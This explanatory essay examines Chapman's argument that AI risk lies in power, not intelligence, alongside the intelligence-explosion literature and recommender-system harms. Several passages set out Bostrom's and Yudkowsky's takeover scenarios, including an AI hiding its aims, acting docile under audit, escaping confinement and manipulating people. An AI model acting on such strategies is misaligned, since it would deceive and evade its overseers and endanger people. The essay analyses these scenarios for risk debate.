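# "Fear power, not intelligence": David Chapman's argument about AI risk

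## Chapman's book and the intelligence-explosion argument it answers

"Fear power, not intelligence" is the short name of an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in David Chapman's 2023 book *Better without AI*. Many writers on those risks worry about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. Chapman thinks they should worry about power instead. "Superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers," Chapman (2023) writes, meaning abilities to affect the world far beyond those people have. He recommends working out which powers an AI system could plausibly acquire and guarding against the harm each could do.

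The phrase "Fear power, not intelligence" comes from the audiobook. Matt Arnold, who narrates the book with Chapman's permission, released this part under that title on his podcast, Fluidity, on 22 October 2023. Chapman's heading in the web text is "Fear AI power".

Chapman has a PhD in artificial intelligence and wrote an earlier book on the subject, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*. Many online readers know him for *Meaningness*, a web book about how people deal with questions of meaning. *Better without AI* is free online and also available in paperback and on Kindle. It has five chapters and a more technical companion text, *Gradient Dissent*, on the defects of current AI technology. Most of *Better without AI* is about what Chapman calls "moderate apocalypses", disasters on the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions that present or near-future AI systems might cause without being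 superintelligent.

According to Fluidity's notes to the episode, Chapman thinks an AI apocalypse is possible and people should try to avert it, but that asking when "it" will happen is futile because nobody has a coherent description of what "it" is or how it would come about. The people he is arguing with believe they do have a description, at least in outline, which goes back to 1965.

### An explosion of intelligence

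I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the intelligence-explosion argument in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now refers to any feedback loop in which an AI improves its own intelligence and so becomes better at improving it further. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

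Good left open how fast this would go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, took up the question in a 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off on average. At 0.9994 the reaction dies away, and at 1.0006 it grows exponentially. Similarly, an AI's improvements to itself would grow exponentially if each one led on average to slightly more than one further improvement.

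Yudkowsky also argued in the paper that people tend to judge minds on too narrow a scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are at nearly the same point. An AI improving from below human level would therefore seem merely dumb for a long time, and then might cross the whole human range in a month or so.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed these ideas into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes three kinds of superintelligence. The first thinks like a human but much faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The second is a very large number of ordinary minds that work together well enough to outperform any present organisation. The third, which his readers have focused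 on most, is as far above human intelligence in quality as human intelligence is above that of chimpanzees or dolphins. He expects that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments would have time to negotiate treaties and train experts during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one everything would depend on preparations already in place. Bostrom concludes that a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

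### The growth relation

Bostrom's reasoning about speed rests on one relation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimisation power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom gives no units for any of these and calls the relation qualitative, so it can be used to show how the shape of the curve depends on R, but not to predict a date.

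Optimisation power comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world's researchers, and the AI itself. At first the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom calls the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined the "crossover", and from then on the AI mainly drives its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates how far away this point can be with a feedback loop that already exists but has very little effect. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees might spend half a percent of their working time searching, so the company becomes 0.05% more productive, and the next improvement comes sooner by about that much.

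If the system is past crossover and supplies all the optimisation power itself, then O = I in suitable units, and how its intelligence grows depends only on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is constant (R = k), then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = I₀e^(t/k), where I₀ is the starting level of intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially, like compound interest, and doubles every 0.69k units of time for as long as recalcitrance stays constant.

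If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier. Then dI/dt = I², which gives I = I₀/(1 − I₀t), so intelligence grows without bound as t approaches 1/I₀. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit within that finite time.

**If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I**, so that R = kI, the system's growing ability and the growing difficulty of the work cancel exactly. Then dI/dt = 1/k and I = I₀ + t/k, which is a straight line. The machine keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so there is no explosion.

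Bostrom works out the constant case and a version of the falling one. For the falling case, he assumes that, before crossover, a steady outside effort c doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. This requires R to fall as 1/I. Once the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, growth follows dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the formula makes it infinite. Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene before then.

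His calculation omits the case in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence, which two critics supplied. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, let both optimisation power and recalcitrance increase linearly with intelligence and found that growth settles to a constant rate. One plausible reason for rising recalcitrance is that a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search harder for each new one. Another, from Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, is that more intelligent systems may be more complex, and so take more intelligence to understand well enough to improve.

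Benthall goes too far in saying that Bostrom never mentions increasing recalcitrance. *Superintelligence* has a passage on low-hanging fruit, and Bostrom holds that a fast or moderate takeoff would remain possible if recalcitrance rose slightly. Hoffman's general equation, dI/dt = AI^α, where I is intelligence and A is a constant, supports this. Growth is exponential when α is 1, reaches infinity in finite time when α is greater than 1, and is polynomial when α is between 0 and 1. But polynomial growth can still be very fast. If recalcitrance rises as the tenth root of intelligence, α is 0.9 and intelligence grows as the tenth power of time, which would be hard to tell from an explosion while living through it. If recalcitrance rises as the square root, intelligence grows much more slowly, as the square of time.

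Bostrom's case that recalcitrance would be low near the human level relies on resources that are already available. A project whose software had just reached human ability could buy more computers and run more copies, or faster ones. A system that read at machine speed with a ten-year-old's understanding could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. In 2014, a commenter under Grace's post asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. The objection looks stronger now, since developers train language models on huge quantities of web text from the start. The gain from reading everything therefore came early and will not arrive as a sudden jump at the human level.

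Grace also wrote the argument out as numbered steps and marked the unstated assumptions it seems to need. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, which could fail in the rising case discussed earlier. Grace did not think the overall argument held.

Benthall tried to settle the matter for one ability, prediction, on the ground that no system can become more intelligent in a domain without predicting better in it. Benthall models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data come in. Such a reasoner can compute its revisions more accurately, until they are perfect, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently rewrite its prior beliefs, because by definition those are whatever it has not learned. The only other way to improve is to get more data, which requires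 interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone will not improve a system much. But the limits on accuracy and speed tell us little unless we know how far below them the system starts. A machine could improve enormously before reaching either limit, and Bostrom's machine can also acquire more hardware.

### From intelligence to power

Even if the explosion happens, the quantity that explodes in all of these equations is intelligence, I. None of them has a term for armies, money, laboratories or votes. An argument that the explosion would end in catastrophe must therefore also explain how a very high I would lead to power, the ability to change the world. Chapman attacks this step, which his opponents defend in several ways.

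The oldest argument is a comparison between species, though Chapman disputes what it proves. Bostrom opens his chapter on the subject by attributing humanity's dominant position to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties compared with other animals. Those faculties let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology accumulated over generations and led to spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. If a small difference in brains produced these results, then anything much more intelligent than humans could be extremely powerful. Writers usually use chimpanzees for the comparison, because they are our near relatives and have no say in what becomes of them.

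*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, uses lions instead. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, but people keep them in zoos. The FAQ then considers the objection that one unarmed human among lions does not dominate anything. It replies that a superintelligence would arrive with human civilisation already built around it, ready to exploit. Its examples are Hitler, who took over much of a continent with oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum and ended up with a fortune in the billions. Neither was superintelligent, so the FAQ treats each as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could manage.

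Bostrom is more systematic. He points out that even if we could measure an AI's intelligence, we would not learn much from it. If we were told that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. So he lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "cognitive superpower". He uses "superpower" more narrowly than Chapman does, for the skills themselves and not for the effects he expects them to have on the world.

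| Cognitive superpower | What Bostrom expects it to make possible |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals; overcoming intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting human supporters; talking its keepers into letting it out; swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Taking over computers; escaping confinement; stealing money; hijacking infrastructure and military robots |
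| Technology research | Creating powerful weapons and surveillance systems; colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

A full superintelligence would have all six, but a system that started with only the first could use it to develop the rest. This is Bostrom's answer to people who imagine a machine that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with people. If the machine is good enough at improving minds, it can give itself social skills.

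Bostrom also shows how a modest head start could turn into a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other advantages big enough to permit complete world domination. If a takeoff takes nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival will have a superintelligence three months before the rival reaches crossover.

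The advantage might belong to the people who run the leading project. Bostrom thinks power would lie more immediately with the AI, which could turn against its makers along with everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by a misaligned AI and takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence as separate dangers.

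Bostrom describes a four-phase scenario for how an AI could itself gain power, setting aside for the moment why it would want to.

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself a little but depends on them for most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. The intelligence explosion follows, and by the end of this phase the system has every superpower in the table.
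3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and hides both its abilities and its aims, perhaps by acting docile. If its makers have kept it on an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or finds a security hole. It then gathers money, computers and human helpers.
4. **Overt implementation.** Secrecy is no longer necessary. The AI may strike directly at humanity with a weapon that it has developed and spread in advance. Or it may simply start building on a planetary scale, and people die because their habitat is gone.

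In the third phase, the AI has to get from a computer into the physical world. Bostrom borrows a scenario for this from Yudkowsky's 2008 paper. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design DNA whose products will do a specified chemical job. It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories that synthesise DNA and ship the results by courier. Then it uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build a better one, repeating the process until it has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom observes that only the design work requires superhuman ability, since gullible people follow instructions from strangers on the internet every day. He says a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and thinks one pair of helping human hands would probably be enough.

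Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's title states its thesis. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. It also notes that the book leaves aside the effects of current AI systems and of more capable ones that fall short of superintelligence, which are the subject of Chapman's book.

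The middle part of the book is a parable about an AI takeover. In the summary given by The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a superintelligent AI explores many ways of gaining power, then designs and releases a virus. The virus spreads easily and seems to cause a mild illness, but it later causes hundreds of rare cancers. As the AI had foreseen, people turn to it for cures, which gives it the influence it wanted. Its plan makes all of humanity depend on it, whereas the AI in the 2008 scenario needed one accomplice with a beaker.

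According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possible scenario. Bostrom calls the details of his own scenario unknowable and warns against dwelling on them, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. He thinks a concrete story can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence would achieve its goals.

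## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Chapman's answer is that nobody has shown it does. His case, which he makes in a short passage of *Better without AI*, breaks down into six claims:

1. Writers on AI risk generally take for granted that superintelligence would produce superpowers. They rarely examine which powers or how, and never in detail.
2. One explanation they do give is that people are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than people would be unimaginably more powerful again.
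3. But for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees.
4. Technologies that added much to human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The cause was apparently cultural evolution, the build-up of knowledge, tools and institutions over generations by learning from others, and not a rise in innate intelligence.
5. The dramatic gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence either.
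6. What intelligence contributes to science and technology is mostly unknown.

If all six are right, the comparison with chimpanzees gives little reason to expect superintelligence to bring superpowers. This would not show that a superintelligence would be weak. Chapman does not try to show that, and he thinks an AI apocalypse is possible.

### What the risk literature does explain

Chapman overstates his complaint about the literature. Bostrom names six superpowers, and the scenario he borrows from Yudkowsky describes in fair detail how an AI could get from protein folding to nanotechnology using mail-order DNA.

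Bostrom's list is much weaker on how a system would acquire these powers. He defines a system with the technology research superpower as one that is very good at developing technology, which leaves open whether more intelligence would give a system that superpower. His answer is that intelligence amplification can supply the other five superpowers, and this may work for skills that depend only on the quality of the mind. But technology research also takes laboratories, materials and time for failed experiments, and in the nanotechnology story almost nothing fails after someone mixes the vials. A fairer version of Chapman's complaint would be that the literature describes some routes to power but offers little evidence that intelligence alone would let a system follow them.

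Bostrom also gives culture more credit than Chapman's summary suggests. Like Chapman, he thinks accumulated knowledge made people powerful, but they differ on how much credit to give the brains that made this accumulation possible.

### Chimpanzees, leopards and culture

A comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, looks for others in which animals of different intelligence live side by side. Chimpanzees share territory with lions and leopards but do not dominate them, and quite often the cats kill them. The author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it. The author concludes that some qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals. Another might separate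 future AI from humans, but the author has seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

One reader quotes Chapman's passage in the comments, and several others also attribute the divide to culture. Another commenter provides the most detailed evidence by summarising *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, react faster in some complex tasks, and do better at games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. People are better at learning from demonstration and forming large groups, so they accumulate techniques that no individual could have invented. European explorers died from lack of local knowledge in places where hunter-gatherers lived comfortably. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their populations fell too low.

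Henrich's evidence supports Chapman's account of how human power grew but fits badly with his dates. According to the commenter, early food processing allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which allowed more culture, which made bigger brains even more useful. Anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding techniques that they learned from one another. They had also settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. It is hard to see how humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees all that time.

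Another commenter, whose view is closer to Chapman's, asks why humans took over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow if they are so inherently smart. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing perhaps 5,000. This delay is good evidence that an individual human mind achieves little without inherited knowledge.

If innate intelligence stayed roughly level over the past 200,000 years while human power rose, then rising intelligence did not cause the rise. But Chapman's history is poor evidence that the human mind made no difference, because chimpanzees lived through the same period and never developed agriculture or writing. Human brains could have been necessary for cultural evolution without being sufficient to start it. Chapman's history therefore refutes the simple view that power rises automatically with intelligence, but does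 little to undermine Bostrom's version, in which better brains made culture possible.

### Could AI repeat the step?

If culture made people powerful, an AI's power would depend on how well it can absorb culture and add to it. The commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* think AI could have large advantages here. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, but an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. The copies would not age, and they could share goals and update one another's memories. Language models already take in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Another commenter thinks AI could accumulate its own culture faster than people do, but does not know how much faster.

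Speed alone might be enough to bring greater power. One commenter imagines being awake for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by developments after a few such days. Humans would be in a similar position if an AI civilisation ran about thirty times as fast as ours. The commenter adds that the analogy works only if the world is full of fast AIs, since one fast thinker among slow people would spend much of its time waiting for them.

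The post's author agrees that AI could be much better than people at preserving and passing on knowledge, but doubts that this would matter as much as the change from hardly doing it to doing it. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), extends this into an argument that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. People have symbolic language and technology that each generation improves on, and chimpanzees have neither. Physics went from nothing to accurate predictions of the planets' motions, and AI can only refine those predictions. Humans once got energy only from food, and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. AI could increase that figure, but people already increase it every year.

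Vinding also thinks this makes it less likely that a single AI will suddenly become far more capable than everyone else. If human power came from networks of people and their tools, we should not expect improving one machine's "brain" to have the effects that comparisons with chimpanzees suggest.

Even a change of degree can be enormous. People had language and cumulative technology long before 1750, so by Vinding's standard the industrial revolution was only a change of degree. Yet it produced what Chapman calls dramatic increases in human power, and the societies that industrialised first conquered many of those that had not.

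### What chess shows

Vinding also uses chess to question scales of intelligence like Yudkowsky's, which put the village idiot right next to Einstein. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict their results against one another. A beginner is rated about 300 and an expert about 2,000 to 2,200. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest any human has reached, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. By these figures, the best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play.

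The history of computer chess also suggests that the human range is wide. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, when they had about a million times as much computing power.

But 700 points is a small gap only on paper. The weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

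where d is the difference in ratings. For d = 700 this gives 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 0.017. Carlsen at his peak could expect about 1.7 points from a hundred games against the perfect player, which might mean three or four draws and no wins. In a contest, that is close to total defeat. The beginner's expected score against Carlsen is far lower, about one in 2.9 million, but the beginner and Carlsen would both lose their matches.

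The ceiling of 3,600 now looks too low. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated above 3,600 on the computer chess list CCRL. Those ratings come from games between programs, so they are not strictly comparable with Carlsen's, but they give no reason to think that 3,600 is the limit.

Chess can show that human ability in one domain covers a wide range and that a machine can go beyond it, but it is much weaker evidence about power in the world. Both players start with equal forces, see the whole board and know the rules, and they only have to think. One player's gain is the other's loss. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that most real interactions are not like this, and offers the game of chicken as an alternative. Two drivers head towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly commits to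 going straight will beat a rational opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. The less intelligent player can therefore win by giving up choices. A more intelligent player could use the same trick, so the example shows only that intelligence does not guarantee victory.

### One mind in a society

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) makes the most useful version of the argument from culture, because she also says where it might fail. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Fetching water could take Alice all day, while Bob can have drinks delivered from other continents. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, mostly that of other people.

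Geniuses also gain little from being in Bob's society, where they mostly live like everyone else. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence. Someone twice as clever as anyone else can buy a larger share of the available technology, but not technology that is twice as good.

Grace thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent decisive weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might do a large part of one such project, but to replace the whole workforce it would need to do the work of a hundred thousand people.

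This argument is strong when applied to a single system just above human level, but much weaker when applied to a million copies of it. Grace says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it goes towards gaining power. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at extracting information from humanity's records and at coordinating, which might give it a larger advantage than a simple comparison of intelligence suggests. But AI systems might lack legal rights, money, trust and access to important positions, which help people turn ability into power and which humans could choose to withhold.

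*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) focuses on trust and authority. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are not in charge. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the government he leads. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else commercially, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. This may not be much comfort because, as one of his readers replies, an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective.

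### Power in place of intelligence

Like Chapman, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on power instead of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans gained it through technology, with little change in their biology. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They think this is more promising than trying to make arbitrarily powerful systems benevolent.

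Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Chapman, arguing that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human-and-AI team. After losing to a computer in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and maintained for years that such teams beat programs alone. According to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' advantage in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks.

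The reply also answers Patel. The most powerful people may not be physicists, but they can hire physicists, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. Intelligence would then be necessary but not sufficient for great power, which is compatible with nearly everything Chapman says about history.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, defends the word "intelligence." It argues that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it does not address Patel's point, since Mozart had no great power either.

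Narayanan and Kapoor offered a test of their view by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the remaining error is unavoidable and that people are already near the limit. AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites findings from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had already overtaken the median member of the public. When the reply appeared, the models were still about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, but that was about a year's progress at recent rates. These figures did not refute the prediction, which is about trained forecasters, but one would also expect to see the gap closing this quickly if the prediction were going to fail.

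### Intelligence in science

Chapman devotes a chapter to his claim that we do not know what intelligence contributes to science. According to the summary in Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), discussions of transformative AI depend on unstated models of both science and intelligence, and it matters if those models are wrong. Chapman recommends finding out what the best scientists and the most intelligent people actually do.

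In mathematics, AI has since supplied some of the missing evidence. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and notes that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August, Scott Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One, which Aaronson's colleague Henry Yuen had worked on, is about what happens when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. Another is about how hard it is to find an approximate answer to the Closest Vector Problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point.

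These results show that an AI can make major discoveries by thinking, given what people have already written down. Grace had already suggested why mathematics might be an exception to her argument about societies. Suppose the hardest problem any human can solve is at level 9. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve a level 10 problem, and an AI that can has overtaken the best mathematician and all of society at once. Adding more people would not help, although it did help with the atomic bomb.

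Mathematics is also unusually well suited to pure thought, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Even there, thought has limits. For many optimisation problems, getting close to the best answer is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, nobody, however intelligent, can devise an efficient method that does this in every case.

Most intellectual work is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that tasks which are easy to measure tend not to resemble professionals' complex work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law. They also contrasted self-contained coding problems, at which AI excelled, with real software engineering, where its effect seemed modest. The coding example is now out of date. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code,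 Anthropic's programming agent, has written about 90% of its own code. But their warning still applies to Bostrom's list of superpowers. An AI that settles a famous conjecture has not shown that it can plan a campaign or win people's trust, so it would be rash to assume that a system strong in one superpower could easily acquire the rest.

Even a system excellent at all kinds of research would have to learn about the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for experiments, in areas from drug testing to economic policy, sets hard limits on how fast AI can extend scientific knowledge. AI Futures Project replies that a sufficiently capable AI would need less data. Teenagers, for example, learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades. Needing less data could greatly reduce the number of experiments, but someone or something would still have to carry out the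 rest.

Protein folding, the first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, gives some idea of how greater intelligence relates to power in practice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a case where AI went far beyond people for reasons other than speed, since accuracy had stalled at about 40% and AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. It became a powerful tool for biologists without gaining any power of its own. Yudkowsky's AI would also have to design proteins for a purpose, get people to make them, and turn the results into working machines.

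## Where dangerous power comes from, and how to guard against it

AlphaFold gave biologists a new ability without acting in the world itself. Chapman thinks an ability can be dangerous whoever uses it. In his account, AI is dangerous when it creates large, unchecked pools of power, and the risk is the same whether people or AI systems exploit them. Timon Ruban, who reviewed Chapman's book on Goodreads in April 2024, thought many of its claims were already out of date but still agreed with this one. He thought such power should worry you equally in the hands of a mind-like AI or "your evil neighbor".

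A database of everyone's movements, messages and purchases is a pool of power. A secret police force could use it to find dissidents, and an AI system could use it to choose which official to blackmail. Deleting the database would prevent both uses, even if we don't know whether an AI could want to blackmail anyone.

Takeover by an AI and takeover by the people who control one pose different risks once someone starts to use the power. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, and eventually dies. An AI system that could copy itself and run its own machines might have neither weakness. Forethought therefore has good reason to list the two separately, even if removing a pool of power would help against both.

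Chapman thinks the debate over whether AI can have real goals is about the wrong thing, because the danger seems to remain even without "real" agency. Takeover stories usually feature mind-like AI, an autonomous agent with its own goals and plans, and sceptics often reply that machines cannot have real goals. In *Fluidity*, Arnold accompanies this chapter with a link to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. White blood cells can destroy bacteria even though they presumably have no plans.

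Chapman concludes that mental characteristics are in the eye of the beholder and mostly irrelevant to AI risk, but they matter to anyone designing safeguards. Bostrom's AI, in its covert phase, would behave well during an audit so that its owners would leave it alone afterwards, which a recommender will not do.

### The Mooglebook scenario

Chapman's main example of dangerous AI without a mind is the recommender system, software that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements each user sees. He uses the invented name Mooglebook for a large technology company that runs one. The basic scenario could happen with existing technology.

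Mooglebook earns its money from advertising, so its software selects whatever keeps people looking and clicking. Suppose one user in fifty responds to a calm post about a new tax, and one in twenty-five to a furious one. The furious post scores twice as high, so the software shows it to more people. The score doesn't measure the post's effects on its readers or their country.

A recommender that cannot write relies on people to write the posts. Writers notice which posts bring them followers and money, and write more like them. Their readers repost, argue and organise. In effect, the AI recruits people to act for it, which requires only a selection rule and a reward, not intention. Chapman thinks that over many rounds, recommenders unintentionally create "artificial ideologies", new sets of political beliefs that spread because they hold attention.

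People who hold these ideologies also work in universities, newspapers, companies and governments. If colleagues no longer share basic assumptions, they fight one another and the institution does its job badly. Chapman expects governments to take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders. In the worst version, generative models optimised for engagement provoke people into political activism that leads to a world war. Chapman also explores a possible path to human extinction, but thinks a "moderate apocalypse" is more likely.

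The violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar is a real case with some of these features. Amnesty International documented that Facebook's systems failed to stop hateful messages about the Rohingya and sometimes promoted them. More than 700,000 people fled abroad, and estimates of the dead range from 25,000 to 43,000. Because Myanmar's army led the violence and the state had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook existed, the case is evidence that a recommender can make an atrocity worse, but not that it can start one.

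Early readers on LessWrong were interested in the scenario but only partly persuaded. One was "not fully sold" on Mooglebook doom but had moved fairly strongly towards believing in it. This reader found one of Chapman's detailed scenarios absurd, then learned from the next chapter that the absurdity was intentional.

In January 2025, *Moderate apocalypses* (chavenet, 2025) recommended the book to members of the discussion site MetaFilter, some of whom were harsher about it. Their comments are informal, and at least one commenter had not finished the book. One thought that only an "overly-online view of human behavior" could make recommender systems seem capable of causing an apocalypse, and that Chapman wildly underestimates how adaptable people are. Another objected that he counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills as "AI", and treats even a shop's suggestions of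 related products as dangerous.

The complaint that the word "AI" is vague is fair, but it barely weakens Chapman's account of the danger. If power is what matters, a harmful recommender system is equally harmful whether or not it is called AI. The vagueness matters more for his proposal to shut AI down, because someone would have to decide what to switch off.

Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested how much recommenders change people's politics in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some of the users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the recommender. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation.

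Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving posts full of partisan hostility down the feed made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving those posts up had roughly the opposite effect.

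These changes are small, which supports the MetaFilter commenter. But Chapman's claim is about whole societies over many years, and an experiment on individuals cannot settle it. Someone whose feed changes for three months still has the same friends, newspapers and politicians, and Mooglebook may already have influenced all of them.

### Persuasion and reach

Chatbots, unlike ordinary recommenders, can argue with each person individually. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them talk to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. It argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The arguments reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

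These were open conversations about a belief each person had described in detail. They are good evidence of what a chatbot can do when it has someone's full attention, but not of what Mooglebook could do in the background.

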